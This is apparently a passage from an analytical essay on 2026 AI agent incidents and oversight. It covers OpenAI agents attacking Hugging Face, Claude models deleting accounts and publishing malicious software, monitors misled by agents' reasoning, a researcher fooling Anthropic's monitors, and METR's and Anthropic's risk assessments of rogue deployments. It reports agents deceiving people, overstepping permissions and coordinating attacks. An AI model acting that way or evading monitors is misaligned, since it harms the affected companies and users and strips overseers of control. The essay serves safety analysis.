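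The first stage looked only for signs of the internet, not for harm, so its 9.2 million flags shouldn't be treated as false alarms. It was right to pass on a transcript that contained a web address, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The 1.9% therefore doesn't measure how often Anthropic's monitors raise false alarms, and it doesn't belong in the first column of the table.

The first stage made harmful runs easier to find by removing most of the harmless ones. The four incidents spanned seven runs, so the share of bad runs rose from one in 69 million to about one in 1.3 million. That is still much rarer than the one in 100,000 in the invented example. If the second stage had wrongly flagged even 0.01% of what it read, people would have had 920 false alarms to check.

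The first stage discarded transcripts that showed no sign of internet access, so the search could have missed an agent that quietly spoiled some research inside Anthropic's own systems. The search is good evidence that Claude hadn't broken into many outside systems unnoticed, but much weaker evidence about sabotage inside the company.

Finding the four known incidents again is some reassurance that the search works. But if a search misses a share m of incidents, independently of one another, its chance of finding all four is

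(1 − m)⁴

This is still 5% when m is 53%, so the result is compatible with a search that misses up to about half of all incidents. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like. A stricter check would be to hide a few hundred made-up incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search found, much as control researchers do when they stage attacks.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the original incidents. Monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the worst case, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the outside systems as simulated. Monitors that can block an action before it happens caught these behaviours reliably. Anthropic is trying to make the later review harder to mislead, but for now an agent's false conclusions may still mislead the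 monitor that reviews its transcript.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing, as its technical report shows.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to agents in a hacking test |
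| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator access to an internal service |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security tool raises another alarm at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI realises that its own agents may have carried out the attack |

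Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and OpenAI took nine days from then to connect the attack with its own models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. When it disclosed the attack, it had already contained it and reported it to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI inquired about the attack the next day as a worried customer.

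OpenAI found out almost by accident. While investigating the July 19 alarm, its staff found Hugging Face login details that the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied it had already cancelled them, because somebody had used them in the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. If the agents had used only login details that Hugging Face didn't know about, and had left no server name behind, OpenAI could have taken much longer to find out.

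The June 27 alarm went off when the tool detected something probing one machine after another on OpenAI's research network. Staff correctly traced this to agents that were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the network, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not see how important the message board was. The base rate may also have played a part, because when agents are told to hack something, most alarms about hacking are harmless, and it is easy to assume that the next one will be too.

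Anthropic has had a similar problem with reviewers. Its automatic monitors flagged some training tasks as flawed, for instance because a model could cheat on them, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. The Anthropic incidents support this, since nobody noticed them for months. The OpenAI case supports it less well, because people there had seen the agents misbehave but hadn't understood how serious it was.

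An attack by hundreds of agents should also be fairly easy to detect. If OpenAI had reviewed a random 1% of the agents' transcripts, the chance of the sample including none of the 700 attackers would have been less than one in a thousand:

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

The same 1% sample would have had a 93% chance of missing all seven of Anthropic's bad runs. Sampling works against large conspiracies but not against a lone agent that does something terrible once. OpenAI had a program that monitored agents' reasoning, but it had focused on agents that employees used for coding and covered research tests less closely.

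OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, though OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the comparison. But the June alarm came two weeks before the attack and made no difference, because nobody saw a need to stop the test. A new rule about how staff respond to alarms may therefore matter more than the improved monitoring. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

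How many harmless sessions staff pause under this rule depends on the false alarm rate. In the invented example, if staff can't quickly dismiss a tenth of the false alarms, they will pause 1,000 harmless sessions a day at a rate of 1%, but only 10 at a rate of 0.01%. A company that pauses 1,000 harmless sessions a day will probably face pressure to relax the rule.

An hour's delay might have been acceptable in July. The agents took just under 13 hours from their first command on a Hugging Face server to gain administrator access across several groups of servers. They moved faster on July 19. The alarm at OpenAI came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in between, agents were able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including login details for its security monitoring tool. This happened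 at 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alarm, according to OpenAI's timeline.

### Working out what happened

A monitor can raise an alarm in seconds, but people may need weeks to understand a large incident. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. If they each worked eight hours a day, they had 144 hours combined. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at one a minute would have taken about 1,170 hours.

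The transcripts were far longer, with most of the roughly 1,300 running to many millions of tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes a person around 50 hours to read. Even at a million tokens each, the whole set would have taken about 65,000 hours. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Greenblatt and his colleagues say the investigation would otherwise have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

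The AI agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They were new copies, not the agents that took part, but whatever made the model willing to join the attack could also have affected its analysis. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change sound harmless. The analysis didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

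Ordinary mistakes were a more certain problem. One AI agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also misread some of the evidence. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a project, but it was usually the name of the agent coordinating hundreds of others.

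OpenAI's decision to let them come back made a large difference. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received a much fuller set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. They then traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a decent check on their account of who wrote what, but their account of the agents' motives relies more on summaries by an AI model that tended to be charitable.

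### Stopping an act or finding it later

Some monitors of AI agents check an action before it happens and can block it. Others read the transcript later, when it may be too late to undo any harm they find.

The faster an agent acts, the less useful an alarm is if a person has to respond to it. In the Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 2,074 actions. It started downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company, and deleted a user account about 70 actions after that. Anthropic reports that the runs in its incidents took between 10 and 34 hours. At an even pace, the model would have started the download about 7 to 25 minutes after finding the company and deleted the account about 30 to 90 minutes after finding it. A person who took an hour to respond would have been too late to prevent the download and might have been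 too late to prevent the deletion. Only a monitor that could block actions automatically would have reliably prevented both.

Late discovery is still useful when people can undo the harm. Hugging Face replaced stolen login details, and OpenAI began rebuilding the servers that its agents had taken over. A company may be able to restore a deleted account if it kept a backup. If an agent secretly spoils an experiment, researchers who find out can rerun it, unless somebody has already relied on the result to release a model.

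Other harms are permanent. Nobody can make a stranger forget a customer's private messages, and changing a password doesn't recover the data an intruder used it to copy. OpenAI's agents placed some of Hugging Face's private data in public parts of its site, where other people could have downloaded it, although the agents had encrypted at least some of it. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour before the repository's security system removed it, but by then the model had a security company's login details.

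Late detection also lets later agents build on an earlier intrusion. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had discovered the first intrusion sooner and cleaned up after it, the second would have been harder.

Withdrawing an agent after its first attack also helps less when the response is slow. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack only on July 25, two weeks after the agents got in. In the example with 10 harmful sessions a day, a company that took two weeks to withdraw its agent would let 140 harmful sessions go ahead unless something blocked them.

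Blocking every suspicious action would interrupt people's work with false alarms. A company could instead reserve its strictest blocking for actions it can't undo, such as deleting records, publishing software or sending data outside, and have people check the rest later. Suppose it runs a million sessions a day and one in a hundred includes such an action. A monitor that wrongly blocks 1% of the sessions it covers would interrupt 100 harmless sessions a day, instead of the 10,000 it would interrupt if it covered them all. The hard part is deciding which actions to block this strictly. An agent that copies customer records into another folder has done nothing permanent, but if it can then send them out in a way the monitor doesn't recognise, blocking the copy was the last chance to stop it.

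## Whether protection lasts as agents become more capable

A monitor detects fewer attacks when the agent disguises them better, so safeguards that work this year could fail next year even if they stay the same. In early 2026, METR tried to find out how close the agents inside AI companies were to defeating such safeguards.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, though any of them could have quietly dropped out. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR assessed whole companies rather than single models just before release. That suits the danger it had in mind, since agents can do harm inside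 a company long before anyone outside has access to them.

METR wanted to know whether agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed, given the safeguards). Motive corresponds to the attack rate in the earlier multiplication, while means and opportunity together determine how often an attack succeeds.

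According to METR's Progress Report, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which an agent would need to stay hidden. These findings came from six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of their own use of agents, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

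On motive, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. The 44 incidents are examples of this. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious step to gain lasting power. It gave little weight to staged tests of how often models misbehave.

The evidence on opportunity concerns the companies' monitors, which had caught many harmful acts but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misaligned agent, could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought doing the same would be very hard for the models of the time, because they had to reason in writing about hard tasks, and monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once.

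METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected substantially more robust rogue deployments to become plausible within months.

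The attack on Hugging Face came less than four months after the period that METR studied. It fits both halves of the judgement, since it went on for days but apparently didn't survive OpenAI's clean-up. But it was a poor test of how robust a rogue deployment could be, because there is little sign that the agents were trying to survive a shutdown.

### Anthropic's argument in steps

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low" in an assessment published on August 14, 2026, up from "very low" in February, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. The assessment covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, known only as Model 2, that the company doesn't plan to release.

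The danger in question is a model with powerful access inside an organisation that uses it to make a later catastrophe more likely. It might spoil safety research, corrupt the training of future models, set up a rogue deployment or distort the decisions of a government. Anthropic makes eight claims about this danger. In plain words, they are:

1. Models probably can't misbehave in secret. If a model were planning or acting against the company, staff would see signs of it.
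2. The misbehaviour that staff have already seen is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. The models seem to be trying too hard to finish their tasks, and not to be after anything else.
3. Staff have very probably not overlooked severe misalignment that affects most of what a model does. Earlier models with similar training showed none, and tests of the new ones found none.
4. A model might still be severely misaligned in particular situations that nobody has tested. The expected harm is low, partly because current models aren't capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan.
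5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misbehaviour that staff know about, or from misalignment that appears only in particular situations.
6. Safeguards would be only somewhat likely to prevent one if hidden misalignment affected most of what the model does.
7. Anthropic has thought of the main ways in which all this could happen.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into the models is low.

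Claims 2 to 6 fit into a longer version of the earlier multiplication. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is

(chance that it exists) × (harm it would do without safeguards) × (share of that harm that gets past the safeguards)

and the total is the sum over the different kinds. For the misbehaviour that staff have seen, the chance that it exists is 1, so the case depends on the harm being small and the safeguards working. For hidden misalignment that affects most of what a model does, the case depends almost entirely on its being very unlikely to exist. Anthropic expresses most of this in words such as "unlikely" and "low", so nobody can check the arithmetic.

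Much of the rest of the argument depends on claim 1. A clean record is reassuring only if a badly misaligned model would have had trouble producing one. If models can misbehave in secret, the worst misbehaviour may have gone unseen, the tests behind claim 3 may have missed something, and staff may not learn of an attack in time to stop it. These failures would happen together, so the argument is weaker than its list of eight claims makes it look.

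Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models are better at hiding things than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale". The attack on Hugging Face made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment arises only when somebody trains for it. When it published the assessment, it also hadn't reviewed the transcripts of the UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a maintainer. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low", so the new rating did not reflect a large change in its view.

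It wasn't sudden either. In an earlier risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would need to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low.

### The same rating for a different reason

METR published its review of this argument in October. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

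When two assessors agree that a model is safe, their reasons matter a great deal for the next model. If the model is safe because its motives are good, a more capable model with the same motives may be safe too. But if it is safe because it isn't good enough at sabotage, the argument weakens with each improvement in capability and will eventually fail.

The date could also come abruptly. Suppose that an act of sabotage takes six steps, that failing at any one of them ruins it, and that an agent manages each step half the time. It succeeds with the whole plan about once in 64 attempts:

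0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Now suppose that the next model manages each step 90% of the time:

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

Testing the steps separately would show performance a little less than doubling, even though the chance of the whole plan working had risen 34-fold. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but any plan that requires many things to go right, including the one Claim 4 depends on, will behave somewhat like this.

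Safeguards depend on weakness too, more than one might think. Part of Anthropic's support for claim 5 is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, which would give the company several chances to notice. If an agent needs five attempts before one works, and monitors catch each attempt half the time, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The same monitors get only one chance to catch an agent that succeeds at its first attempt, and they catch it 50% of the time. A safeguard that performs very well against a clumsy agent may do so largely because the agent's failed attempts give the monitors more chances to catch it.

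A control result such as Ctrl-Z's can also stop holding as agents become more capable, but researchers can repeat the experiment with a better attacker and strengthen whatever fails. If the argument for safety is instead that a model is too weak to do something harmful, it fails once the model can do it, and researchers need a different argument.

### A year of agreeing for this reason

In a 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, METR thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. It considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

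METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 account of automated research, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research in key domains.

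In November, when METR reviewed the same part of the August report, it still thought that the risk from the July models was low. But in about half a year it had gone from thinking that the models couldn't do this kind of work to finding it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Although its risk rating had changed by only one word, the argument from the models' weakness was becoming harder to make.

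Weakness is also getting harder to measure. To argue from weakness, an assessor needs tests that the model fails, because these show what it can't do. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR relied instead on other evidence: Mythos 5 seemed to be in line with the general trend, sometimes misread subtle instructions, and focused on poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

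I think the judgement was reasonable, but it was about research. An agent might be a poor researcher and still be good enough at hiding, or the other way round. Hard tests of stealth and of anticipating opponents would help most, since those are the abilities METR found lacking in the spring.

A review can also be out of date by the time it comes out. Anthropic's rating applied to July 15, and METR's review of it came out 97 days later, on October 20. To use two invented rates, if an agent's chance of getting past a given set of safeguards doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 in that time, and if it doubled every two months, it would have tripled. Anthropic had released newer models by October, and a careful review of an older model is little help in judging a newer one if the older one was safe mainly because it wasn't very capable.

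*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published for UK AISI in December, reported that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. METR's spring judgement depended on one of these properties, that agents had to reason in writing. If agents become more capable while overseers can see less of what they are doing, agents will have both more means and more opportunity to cause harm.

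### Do safeguards buy time?

People draw two opposite conclusions from this. One is that safeguards are worth having even though they won't last, because they keep models under control while researchers learn how to give them better motives. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. On that view, the most important work is still to be done, so time to do it is valuable.

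How much time do safeguards buy? Suppose again that an agent's chance of getting past them doubles at a steady rate. Making them better by some factor then delays the day when the risk becomes unacceptable by

doubling time × log₂(factor)

Safeguards that are ten times better extend protection by 3.3 doublings, which is about 13 months if abilities double every four months but less than seven months if they double every two. Steady doubling is also the more favorable case. If abilities jump, as in the example with six steps, one new model could eliminate a year's worth of protection.

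In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead over competitors to do alignment research. CA23 grants that this is one of the few fully worked-out plans anybody has, but expects the lead, as things stand, to be less than a month. Hardly anyone thinks a month would be enough to solve alignment.

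This is a good objection to a plan that saves alignment for a pause at the end, but it applies less to safeguards. Researchers can work on alignment while development continues, so they also have the months before the pause, provided the safeguards hold that long. If companies agreed to stop at the same level, the pause itself would be longer, because nobody would be catching up.

Anyone who says that safeguards give us time still has a lot to show, starting with whether the safeguards work against a capable attacker. The METR researcher's weeks inside Anthropic were a test of that kind, and the monitors failed it. If a later version could withstand skilled people who know how it works, the case for safety would hold even if agents became as good as people at getting past it. The case would last longer than it does now, though it would still fail eventually, when agents became better than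 people.

They should also show that they are using the time well. The attack rate should fall from one model to the next, including in situations that the models don't recognise as tests. Anthropic's experiment with extra training tasks is a start, though only in simulations. If attacks don't become rarer as models get better at evading the safeguards, the company is wasting the time it has.

Finally, a delay is of little use unless the company is willing to stop when the time runs out. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company may sensibly want flexibility when its competitors have made no such promise, but without the commitments outsiders can't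 know what finding, if any, would make Anthropic stop.

### Or do they give false comfort?

The opposite conclusion is that the safeguards make people feel safer than they are. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee advanced systems. If that is right, a company could keep citing its monitors as a safeguard for some time after they stopped providing much protection.

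Safeguards are getting worse relative to the agents, but that doesn't show that the safeguards do harm. Kulveit's comparison with a dam holds only if safeguards lead people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, and these extra risks outweigh the protection.

A company would cancel out safeguards that stop 90% of attacks if it gave its agents about ten times as much sensitive work as it would have without them. If the safeguards stop only half of the attacks, about twice as much work is enough. The worry about false comfort is therefore most serious when a company believes its safeguards stop 90% of attacks but they really stop half, because it acts on an expected tenfold reduction in successful attacks and gets only a twofold one.

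I haven't seen evidence that safeguards have had an effect this large. If anything, the summer's incidents suggest the opposite, since OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking tests with patchy monitoring and neither seems to have needed much reassurance first. Competition is a simpler explanation of why they use agents so widely, and it would continue without the safeguards.

The comfort that worries me more comes from the ratings. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk from a model is actually high. Suppose too that a company's method produces the answer "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, and still produces it 60% of the time when the risk is high. After the company announces "low", the chance that the risk is high has fallen only from 20% to

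(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

A reader who takes the announcement at face value will think it has fallen much further. When METR questions whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, it is questioning that 60%. Nobody knows the real figure, but a company could learn something about it by asking its assessors to rate a model that other staff had secretly trained to be dangerous.

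Companies could also state in advance which of their claims depend on a model being unable to do something, and which test results would make them withdraw those claims. Readers could then tell from the tests that a claim no longer holds, instead of learning it from an incident. METR tentatively planned to repeat its study of the four companies in late 2026. If METR finds that agents can now hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, a company that still calls the risk low will have to base that claim on its safeguards or its models' motives, neither of which METR was willing to rely on in October.
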